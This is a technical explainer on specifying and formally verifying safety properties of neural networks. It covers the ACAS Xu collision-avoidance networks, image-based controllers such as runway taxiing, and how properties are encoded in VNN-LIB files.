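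Property 7 forbids strong turns for every possible input to N1,9, the network for no previous turn and 100 seconds of vertical separation. Reluplex could not resolve it, but in 2026 the verifier α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. It is still unclear whether the counterexample reveals a needless sharp turn or is a combination of distance, angle and speed that never occurs in flight. Finding out requires comparing it with the lookup table.

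The 2026 competition also included 50 new problems called "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four tools found counterexamples to all of them. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of this benchmark when they published. Without knowing the reason for a requirement, readers can't tell from even 50 counterexamples whether the network or the requirement is at fault.

Sometimes the verifier is wrong. Reluplex reported that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but later work puts the number at 34. An exact analysis in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) found that the property holds on N3,3, and the 2026 tools proved it on both N3,3 and N4,2, so at least one of Reluplex's 2017 counterexamples was false. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples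 on two safe networks, which may explain the difference.

### Revising a property after a counterexample

These cases suggest an order for investigating a counterexample:

1. Run the network on the input. If the output satisfies the postcondition after all, the verifier is at fault.
2. Check whether the situation can occur in operation. If it can't, narrow the precondition and record why.
3. Find out what the right output would have been, from a source other than the network. For ACAS Xu, this could be the lookup table or an expert in collision avoidance.
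4. If the network's output is wrong, retrain it and check every property again, since retraining can break a property that used to hold.
5. If the output is acceptable, write a new property that states what is acceptable, and try to prove that.

The last step is to turn the excuse for a failure into a revised property and try to prove it. For property 2, the excuse was that networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The matching postcondition is that the lowest score belongs either to "clear of conflict" or to the previous advisory, which is the form property 8 already has. A proof would confirm the excuse and give the team a useful guarantee, while a counterexample would show behavior that the excuse doesn't explain. Katz and colleagues report no such revision, and the competition still uses the original property 2.

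A team that rewrites a property after seeing a counterexample can end up describing whatever its network already does. The team can guard against this by settling on the new wording before running the verifier again and keeping a record of the old property and its result.

### Setting the thresholds

The same problems can be caught earlier, while the numbers are being chosen. The first step is to give every number a reason that someone else can check. For example, the distance in property 3 could come from a requirement that the aircraft pass at least 500 feet apart. At 980 feet per second, a strong turn takes about 4.4 seconds to move the aircraft 500 feet sideways. If the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second, the turn has to start when they are about 8,600 feet apart. At their top speeds of 1,200 feet per second each, it has to start at about 9,600 feet. These figures assume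 that the turn starts immediately and that the intruder flies straight, so a real threshold would need a margin for delay.

The other numbers can be derived in a similar way:

| Part of property 3 | Published value | Where a number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | The distance at which a turn still works: up to about 9,600 feet, plus a margin |
| Bearing | Within 0.06 radians | The 500-foot gap seen from that distance, plus the sensor's error |
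| Relative heading | At least 3.10 | How far off head-on a course can be and still lead to a close pass, on both sides |
| Speeds | At least 980 and 960 feet per second | The speeds at which the aircraft and likely intruders fly |

The numbers chosen for distance and bearing depend on each other. At a distance of 8,600 feet, an intruder 500 feet to one side has a bearing of 0.058 radians, so a limit of 0.06 would be about right. At 1,500 feet, the same limit covers only 90 feet to each side. An intruder 200 feet to the side would not count as "directly ahead", even though it would pass much closer than 500 feet.

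Next, someone has to approve the numbers. Katz and colleagues do not record who judged the failures of property 2 acceptable, so nobody can ask that person whether the judgement extends to the five networks added later. A useful record includes who approved each threshold, why, and for which networks. The approver should know the application, because a verification specialist may have no basis for judging whether 500 feet is enough. It also helps to show the approver examples just inside and just outside each limit. An expert who sees that a heading of 3.14 is covered and −3.14 is not will spot the mistake more easily than one who reads "heading ≥ 3.10".

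The third step is to move each threshold and run the verifier again. Katz and colleagues did this for local robustness, testing five inputs at five distances. Around one input, the network's advice stayed the same within 0.025 but not within 0.05, while around some others it stayed the same even within 0.1. They concluded that each input would need its own acceptable threshold.

A team can now do the same for the ten properties. Trying ten values for each of the five inputs on all 45 networks takes 2,250 runs, or less than two hours at 3 seconds each, though wider regions can take longer. If a property still holds well beyond its threshold, the team can widen the property and get a stronger guarantee. If it fails just beyond the threshold, the team should ask whether the threshold marks a real change in what is safe or whether someone chose it because the proof worked there.

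The last step is to check each network separately for gaps between the properties. A wrong "clear of conflict" is most dangerous on N1,1, the network for no previous turn and no vertical separation left. In the 2017 set, only properties 3, 4 and 5 forbid that advisory on N1,1, and together they cover about 1 part in 33 million of its input volume. They require an alert at 250 to 400 feet and at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, but at no distance in between. If an intruder is 1,000 feet away and coming straight at the aircraft, none of the ten properties forbids N1,1 from advising "clear of conflict".

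Several simple checks would have revealed such gaps:

- List the covered range of each input side by side, and look for holes.
- Mirror each property. Property 5 covers an intruder on the left, but no property requires "strong left" for the same intruder on the right.
- Look for conditions with an equals sign, such as the heading in property 4, and for angles near the ends of their scale.
- Take a large set of realistic encounters, such as the 1.5 million simulated ones from earlier certification work, and count how many dangerous ones no property covers.

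Another approach derives properties from the network itself. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) looks for patterns of active and inactive neurons that go with a particular output, then uses a modified Reluplex to prove that every input with the pattern gets that output. From one such pattern in an ACAS Xu network, the researchers derived 3,600 properties of the inputs and proved them all, at about a minute each. Domain experts confirmed that one property found in the study was valid and new to them. Since these properties describe what the network already does, proving one does not show that the behaviour is safe. But they give experts concrete rules to accept or reject, including some for situations that nobody had thought to specify.

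## Specifying safety for networks that read images

Engineers can argue about the ACAS Xu thresholds because each one refers to a distance, an angle or a speed. A network that reads images takes in the brightness of hundreds to millions of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. For example, a rule might require a car to brake when a stop sign comes into view. The postcondition is easy to write because braking is one of the network's outputs. The precondition would have to describe, in pixel values, every possible image of a stop sign, whatever its position, shape, angle or colour. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that anyone who could write this formula would not need machine learning, because they could program a detector directly from it.

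Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the quantities people understand and the vectors a network works on. For the car in the cross-wind, the formula (x + 4)/8 bridged the gap. For a camera, the embedding function is the whole physical process that turns a scene into an image. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that "a car 5 metres ahead" does not determine the image, which also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

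Researchers therefore replace the missing precondition with something they can write down: a region around known images, a family of distortions, a second network, or a model that generates images.

### Small regions around known images

Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the images that the network will receive in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the images in a dataset. The most common substitute is local robustness within a radius ε of a reference image.

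Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1/255 lets each pixel become one level brighter or darker. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has up to 3⁷⁸⁴ such variants, or about 10³⁷⁴. A proof for this radius covers them all, but they look the same to a person. If the whole scene becomes two levels brighter, the image is outside the region the proof covers. If the sign moves by one pixel, a pixel on its edge can go from nearly black to nearly white, a change of almost 1, which also puts the image outside the region.

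A team could base the radius on a measurement, for example by photographing a fixed scene many times and recording how much sensor noise changes each pixel. But the radius often depends on what the verifier can prove. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) say in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that they aim for the largest radius they can verify and reduce it as necessary. A radius chosen this way reflects the network and the verifier, and has no link to a hazard.

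The same paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to show how far verified regions are from covering new images. The table puts the paper's distances on a common scale, along with two reference points.

| Largest change to any pixel | Brightness levels | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | A change nobody can see |
| 0.05 | 13 | The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition |
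| 0.2 | 51 | Enough to alter one training image of a 1 so that the network reads it as an 8 |
| 0.5 | 128 | Enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey |
| 0.5294 | 135 | The distance from one test image of a 1 to the nearest training image |

The verified region around that training image cannot include the altered image, so it must be smaller than 0.2 and cannot reach the test image, which is 0.5294 away. For every digit, even the two most similar images were much further apart than 0.05. The researchers report that regions around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

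Better training cannot solve this problem. At a radius of 0.5, the regions around every 1 and every 7 all contain the uniform grey image, so a network would have to give that image both labels, which no classifier can do. Yet the region must be even larger to include the test image.

A network can also be robustly wrong, for instance by reading every image in the region around a stop sign as a speed limit. Using a human-assigned label in the postcondition instead of the network's own exposes such errors on the reference images but not on any others. Randomised smoothing, which certifies larger networks by sampling noisy copies of an image, has the same limitation because it also certifies only a region around that image.

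Local robustness is still the standard test problem for verifiers. Ladner and colleagues use it as their example of a typical problem in the 2026 competition, with one image, one radius and one time limit. It is a reasonable specification if the hazard is a small disturbance to each pixel, such as sensor noise. Verifying it gives very little evidence about whether a car will stop at a sign it has never seen.

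### Regions defined by the network's neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues propose a precondition on neurons instead of pixels. They run all the training images of a digit through the network and record which ReLUs are active. The pattern includes a neuron as "on" if it is active for at least a share δ of the images, and as "off" if it is active for at most 1 − δ. It leaves out all other neurons. The property to verify is that the network labels every input matching the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1, however different its pixels are from those of any training image.

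Lowering δ lets more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. The test set has 1,135 images of a 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 that match | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, a verifier proved the property over the entire input space. This is a large improvement on 0%, but 1 is the easiest digit because its images resemble one another the most. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images had a match, based on the published counts.

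The results were weaker for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. No pattern existed at a δ of 1.00, so the researchers combined stricter patterns with a radius. At a radius of 0.12 and a δ of 0.90, they verified 3 of 7 images, checking each against only one wrong label. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by coarsening the patterns to use fewer neurons, so that each proof covers more inputs.

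This approach has a weakness because the precondition comes from the network under test. A handwritten 1 that the network misclassifies will probably activate different neurons and so fall outside the pattern. The proof then doesn't cover it, and the error doesn't count as a counterexample. The patterns found in the ACAS Xu networks had the same problem, but experts could read the resulting rules in terms of distances and angles. Nobody can review a list of several hundred neurons like that. The region can also contain images that no person would recognise as a digit.

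A verified pattern is more useful while the network is running. If a new image matches no verified pattern, the system can detect that it has no guarantee for that image and slow down or hand over control.

### Distortions with a physical meaning

Changes in rotation, blur or lighting can leave an image's correct label unchanged even if they alter the pixels a great deal, as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out. A specification can describe such a change directly. Simple fog, for example, blends each pixel with light grey:

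new pixel = (1 − t) · old pixel + t · 0.8

The precondition is that t lies between 0 and, say, 0.4. A black pixel's value can then rise by 0.32, more than six times the competition's largest radius, but the verifier has only one unknown to handle. Real fog is thicker in front of distant objects, so a realistic specification would also need the distance to each part of the scene.

Camera movements are harder because each pixel then depends nonlinearly on the angle. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) handles camera rotations and shifts. A homography maps one view of a flat surface to another. The table gives the share of images for which the network's answer was proved robust, as a range across the networks tested.

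| Camera movement | Handwritten digits (3 networks) | CIFAR-10 photographs (3 networks) | Traffic signs (1 network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll of up to 5° | 48–63% | 57–73% | 0% |
| Yaw of up to 5° | 7–25% | 1–7% | 0% |
| Pitch of up to 5° | 2–5% | 2–10% | 0% |
| Shift of up to 1 metre along the x-axis | 40–52% | 9–21% | 0% |

Time-outs partly explain some of the low figures for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The method proved nothing for the traffic-sign task, which is the closest of the three to the stop-sign rule. The paper lists no time-outs for that network, so a longer time limit would probably not have helped.

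The output can also have a physical meaning. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo et al., 2024) verifies networks that find landmarks in an image, which a separate calculation then uses to work out an object's position. A designer can require the position to be correct to within 1 metre, and the method converts this into a tolerance for each landmark. The precondition covers every blend of a given set of altered images. This works well for lighting, because a blend of a bright and a dark photograph looks like one taken in intermediate light, but less well for movement, because a blend of two photographs of a moving car shows two faint cars.

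Someone still has to decide how much fog or rotation the network must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets this limit by requiring the network to cope with any change that does not affect human performance. The paper defines two requirements. Correctness-preservation is about whether the network's answers stay right as the image changes, and prediction-preservation is about whether they stay the same. Tests on 13 image classifiers revealed reliability gaps that existing methods had missed.

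These were tests rather than proofs, but a verifier could use the same limit. A team could show people stop signs in simulated fog, find the value of t at which people start to misread them, and use it in the precondition. Others could then check the justification for that number, which they couldn't do for the ACAS Xu thresholds. But the limit measures how well people see, and matching it may not be enough for safety. If people misread signs in thick fog, the car still needs a rule for thick fog, such as driving slowly.

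Any such specification covers only the distortions it lists. Networks trained on a standard set of 19 distortions can overfit to particular types, according to the 2025 paper on corruptions. A proof for fog and rotation likewise gives no assurance about snow on the lens. The proof also starts from particular photographs, so it does not extend to a sign that looks different from all of them.

### A second network inside the specification

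Xie and colleagues avoid reference images altogether by training a second network, g, to recognise stop signs. With f as the network that drives the car, the property becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can treat f and g together as one larger network, so existing methods apply. The researchers built a prototype on an existing verifier and tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In the 2026 competition, the standard file format for properties began to allow several networks in one property, which makes such specifications easier to share.

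Suppose a verifier proves this property. What the proof guarantees for a particular image depends on whether g is right:

| | Stop sign in the image | No stop sign in the image |
|---|---|---|
| g reports a sign | The car brakes, as intended | The car brakes for no reason |
| g reports no sign | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The danger arises when g misses a sign. If snow covers part of a sign and neither f nor g recognises it, the property still holds even though the car drives on. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to make shared errors less likely. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a common reference.

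The specification network g can also raise false alarms. The verifier searches all possible images, including static that g misclassifies as a stop sign. If the driving network f doesn't brake for one of these images, the verifier reports a counterexample that has nothing to do with driving. Another specification network could help by recognising which images are realistic, but its errors would then affect the proof.

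Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied a related idea to a network from Audi that chooses the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Their method has four steps:

1. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right.
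2. A small network, the characteriser, learns to predict this label from the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network.
3. The researchers record the range of values that each of these neurons takes on the training images.
4. The verifier checks only the last layers. It looks for neuron values within the recorded ranges for which the characteriser reports a right bend and the output is far left.

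This makes it feasible to verify a very large network, because the verifier does not have to analyze the pixels. But the proof holds only if the neurons stay within their recorded ranges during driving, so a runtime monitor has to check their values and raise a warning if one falls outside its range.

The researchers proved the property about steering far left, provided the assumptions hold. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network was at fault. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the characteriser did little better than chance. They attributed this to the last layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. A safety rule about a neighbouring car may therefore be impossible to specify this way, because the network discards the information about that car.

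Cheng and colleagues also consider a characteriser that makes mistakes. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. The proof omits these images, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. (They add the condition that the network behaves safely on any training images the characteriser missed.)

This figure can be misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a stop sign, and the characteriser never reports one. Then γ is 0.001 and the guarantee appears to be 99.9%, although the proof covers no images with stop signs. A better measure is the miss rate, the share of images with a stop sign that the characteriser fails to report, which is 100% here.

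A proof that relies on a second, unproved network, such as a stop sign detector, shows only that the two networks agree. It can still be useful, because detecting a stop sign is a narrower task than driving, and a team can measure the detector's miss rate separately. But if the detector misses 2% of signs, the proof offers no protection for those signs.

### Generating the images for an aircraft that taxis by camera

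Some systems depend on only a few physical quantities, even though they observe them through a camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a controller that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line, and its heading error θ, the angle between its heading and the runway. The network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

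steering angle = −0.74 · (estimated p) − 0.44 · (estimated θ)

The safety rule, that the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, is easy to write in terms of p. It is harder to specify which images the camera can produce at a given p and θ. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to produce these images. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from the training images, and this competition improves both. The generator here takes p, θ and two extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

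Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs in place of 128 pixels. The verification then works as follows:

1. Divide the possible states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any permitted values of the latent variables.
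3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
4. Repeat this to find out whether it could ever leave the runway.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If its initial heading error is at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Cai and colleagues later calculated two steps at a time, which avoided some of the rounding to whole cells and reduced this final region from 661 cells to 240.

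These guarantees apply to images the generator can produce, which differ from real photographs. Its training images all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. After a first round of verification, they also narrowed the precondition because extreme values of the latent variables often produced distorted images. They cut the range of both variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. The change was sensible, and they checked that the generator still matched the training images about as well, but the proof no longer covers the removed combinations.

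To measure how closely the generator matches the simulator, the researchers calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. In the worst case, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle, which shows that the generator imitates the simulator well. The researchers did not compare the generator's images with photographs from a real aircraft.

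A model can leave out conditions that matter, such as lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) analysed TaxiNet, a larger network that Boeing developed for the same task. On a dataset from Boeing, the network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues measured how often the network made each error, rather than generating images, and used these frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. Over 40 time steps from a good starting position, the worst-case probability was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

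### Newer camera models

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions a range of ±0.8 covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables. Its model produces exactly one image for each state and learns to reproduce the details that affect the controller's actions. On four tasks, the verifier's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the proof cannot cover variation in lighting or weather, because the model has only one image per state.

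*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but ties each one to a physical quantity such as lighting. The precondition then covers a stated range of physical conditions, which an engineer can compare with those expected in use. On the taxiing task, the paper's smallest model reproduced unseen simulator images better than the earlier GAN, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

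Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that must brake before it reaches an obstacle. Cai and colleagues had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of the remaining cells, which took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Of the 10,000 cells, 6,536 are safe, and 3,464 contain a starting state from which the car hits the obstacle.

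That complete result is for the older greyscale GAN, which reproduces the scene poorly. It scores 0.449 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Akinwande and colleagues' own colour model scores 0.823, but they have settled just over 80% of the cells with it so far. To get that far, they replaced the network that estimates distance with one that is easier to verify but less accurate. Its average error is 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for a network of the original design and size. Both camera models imitate a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects them to a real camera.

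### How to tell when an assumption fails

Each method replaces the missing formula with an assumption that a team can test on new images:

| Method | What it assumes | How to detect a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Images in operation lie within the radius of a correctly labelled reference image | Measure the distance from new images to the nearest reference image |
| Activation patterns | Images that matter match a verified pattern, and images of other things do not | Count how many new images of each class match; flag any that match no pattern during operation |
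| Physical distortions | The listed changes, within their limits, are the ones that occur | Compare the simulated changes with photographs taken in real fog, rain or darkness |
| Second network | It recognises the condition whenever it is present | Measure its miss rate on images that neither network has seen; monitor neuron ranges during operation |
| Generative model | It can produce every image that the camera can | Measure the distance from new photographs to the nearest generated image, and compare the controller's outputs for the two |

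For generative models, measuring the distance alone is not enough, because a small change to an image can alter the controller's output. One remedy is to combine generated images with pixel noise, which Katz, Corso and colleagues proposed as future work. If every real photograph lies within some distance r of a generated image for the same state, the verifier can check the controller on all images within r of the generated ones, and the proof then covers the real photographs too. This makes verification much harder, because the individual pixels become unknowns again.

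Conditions can also change after the checks are complete. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee that adapts to the system's operating conditions instead of relying on a fixed error bound. So far they have evaluated it on a synthetic example and a simple simulated car.

All of these checks depend on which images the team collects. A team that tested TaxiNet only in bright light would not find out how badly it does in the dark.

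## Writing the property in a form a verifier can read

A verifier takes two files, one with the trained network and one with the property. Even after a team has settled the numbers, a mistake in writing the property file can make the verifier return "proved" for a network that does what the property forbids. Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, which forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, is short enough to follow from plain English to the finished file.

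### From feet to the network's units

The ACAS Xu networks do not take in feet, radians and feet per second. Their developers rescaled each input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, so the file has to use rescaled values too. DNNV's *Examples*, a page in the documentation of a tool for running verifiers, gives the constants. For a distance of 1,500 feet:

(1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.30353

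The other limits follow in the same way:

| Input | Mean | Range | Property 3 in ordinary units | Property 3 in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| Bearing | 0 | 2π | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| Relative heading | 0 | 2π | 3.10 to π radians | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 650 | 1,100 | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
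| Intruder's speed | 600 | 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

These values match the ones in CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for another tool of this kind. (The odd distance in properties 1 and 2, 55,947.691 feet, turns out to be exactly 0.6 on this scale.)

Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to at most 1,500, which the tutorial writes as 3.991 because scores have their own scale. A file that kept 1,500 would allow scores up to about 561,000, making the limit meaningless. Property 3 avoids this problem because it only compares the five scores with one another, and they all share one scale.

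### Why the file describes a counterexample

A verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, so the file has to describe that input. Where the property has the form "for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", the file states the opposite:

there is an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not.

The property file keeps the precondition and negates the postcondition. Under the 2026 competition rules described by Ladner and colleagues, every property file defines a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

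Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, since the lowest score wins. The opposite is that its score is at most as high as each of the other four. In VNN-LIB, the standard file format for such properties, the result could look like this, after an opening line that gives the version of the format:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

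(assert (and (>= X[0,0] -0.3035311561) (<= X[0,0] -0.2985528119)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] -0.0095492966) (<= X[0,1]  0.0095492966)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2]  0.4933803236) (<= X[0,2]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3]  0.3)          (<= X[0,3]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,4]  0.3)          (<= X[0,4]  0.5)))

(assert (and (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])
             (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]) (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4])))
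```

The operator comes first, so `(<= a b)` means a ≤ b. Indices start at 0, so `X[0,0]` is the distance and `Y[0,0]` is the score for "clear of conflict". The example assumes the network file stores its inputs and outputs each as one row of five numbers. A counterexample has to satisfy all six assertions.

Negation also swaps "and" with "or". Property 10 requires the network to choose "clear of conflict", and it fails if the network chooses any of the other four advisories, so its file needs an "or" over four comparisons.

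The specification's writer also needs to decide whether a tie satisfies the property. CAISAR's tutorial first explains property 3 as a condition that allows a tie for the lowest score, but the code it then gives counts the same tie as a violation. The right choice depends on which advisory the aircraft's software picks when two scores are equal.

If a team forgets to negate the postcondition, the verifier searches for good behaviour instead of bad. Suppose a network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" throughout the region. The verifier finds no input that produces good behaviour and returns "unsatisfiable", which the team misreads as a proof of safety.

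### An input that can only be yes or no

Rescaling is a simple case of the embedding gap, because every rescaled distance still corresponds to a distance in feet. Other encodings allow values with no real-world meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. A file can restrict the input to these two values with an "or", but each "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual solution is to write 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 instead, which also allows values such as 0.97 that mean neither yes nor no.

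A network with one yes/no input s shows the effect:

y = ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 0.5)

The output y is 0 for both inputs that can occur, so both satisfy the property y ≤ 0.2. The verifier still reports a violation, because y is 0.5 at s = 0.5. The output exceeds 0.2 for every s between 0.2 and 0.8, which is three-fifths of the interval.

A proof for the whole interval also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample may be meaningless if its value of s falls between them. If a counterexample has s = 0.5, the team can rerun the verifier with s fixed at 0 and then at 1. ACAS Xu avoids this problem for the previous advisory by using separate networks for each value.

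Image classifiers have the same problem on a larger scale. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) point out that existing work often neglects whether a counterexample is genuine, and that some counterexamples violate the written specification even though an expert in the field would not consider them valid.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left open

Most verifiers read the first version of VNN-LIB, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four faults in it:

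- It has no precise grammar, so different verifiers accept incompatible variants of the format.
- It allows only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of one network, people merge the copies into a single file, which is then no longer the file they deploy.
- It has no number types. Networks run on rounded numbers and many verifiers calculate as if they were exact, but an author has no way to state which is meant.
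- It has no formal semantics, meaning a rule that determines exactly which mathematical problem a file represents. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier or a translation tool handles the format correctly.

Files in this version can also be very long. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for small images that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

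Version 2.0 adds the missing grammar and requires the author to declare each network, as in the file for property 3. The word `real` in that file lets the verifier ignore rounding, so the result may not hold for the network as it runs. To request a result for 32-bit floating-point numbers, the author writes `float32` instead.

A file can now declare several networks. It can mark two of them as the same network, which is useful for monotonicity, or as having the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining. The verifier can then reuse results from one for the other. A file can also constrain neurons inside the network, which is necessary for properties based on activation patterns.

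Giving the format an exact meaning was harder, because a property file refers to a separate network file. That file is usually in ONNX, a common exchange format that has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format has to supply, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. They call this list a network theory and define VNN-LIB in terms of it. Once someone fills in the list for a version of ONNX, every property file has one exact meaning, but nobody has yet published the formal semantics needed to do this.

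The whole standard is also written in Agda, a theorem prover, which checks that its definitions are consistent with each other. This gives anyone who wants to prove a verifier correct an exact statement to prove, though it does not guarantee that any particular verifier is correct.

The new type rules catch some mistakes before verification starts. For example, they reject `Y[0,5]` for a network with five outputs, and a network file whose inputs have the wrong shape. They cannot detect a distance in feet where the network takes a rescaled one, because both are numbers.

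The competition adopted the new version quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track had a version 2.0 file, and that some in the extended track had only that version. The verifiers could handle most of these files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Writing the property in feet

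Few experts in collision avoidance could review a file that gives a distance as −0.3035311561. Higher-level languages let the author write the property in ordinary units and leave the conversion to a program.

In Vehicle, the language used for the car in the cross-wind, the user states the limits in metres and includes the rescaling formula in the specification. Vehicle then produces versions of the specification for the verifier, for the theorem prover and for training the network. Daggitt and colleagues note that people otherwise tend to write the training version separately.

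The conversion is more than a change of notation, because VNN-LIB can refer only to what goes into and comes out of the network. Suppose the author writes d ≥ 1,500, where d is the distance in feet. The network never receives d. It receives x = (d − 19,791.091) / 60,261, so the compiler has to solve for d and substitute the result:

60,261 · x + 19,791.091 ≥ 1,500

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes how Vehicle does this when each network input combines several quantities. If the network receives a + b and a − b, the compiler recovers a as half their sum and b as half their difference. A 28-by-28-pixel image produces 784 such equations, and the standard method of solving them takes time that grows with the cube of their number. On a set of representative specifications, the time taken by the paper's method grew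 in proportion to the size of the input.

The compiler can handle a property only if it can reverse the calculation that produces the network's inputs. It also cannot handle properties that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every position of the intruder there is a safe speed".

CAISAR extends Why3, an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. Its ACAS Xu example names the inputs and advisories, so users write `clear_of_conflict` rather than 0, and it defines conditions such as `directly_ahead` in radians. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAISAR can pass a specification to nine verification tools, which helps when one of them fails. When the tutorial checked property 3 on the network N1,1, the verifier Marabou reached the ten-minute limit, but nnenum proved the property from the same specification.

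Cordeiro and colleagues compare the two languages. Vehicle can carry a result over into a proof about the whole system, but it connects to far fewer verifiers. CAISAR's types do not record the length of a vector, so some errors that Vehicle would catch in advance appear only when the program runs. Neither language checks whether the constants are correct. CAISAR's example file drops the decimals from the mean distance, leaving 19,791, which shifts each distance by about an inch. That error is harmless here, but a much larger one would also go undetected.

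### Moving part of the property into the network

Some verifiers accept only very simple postconditions. Users can work around this by adding layers to the network that calculate whether the property holds. MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does this with a function that can check only whether one chosen output is always the highest.

The tutorial first multiplies all scores by −1, so that the highest score wins. For property 3, it then adds layers that find the highest of the four turn scores. ReLUs can do this exactly, because

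max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

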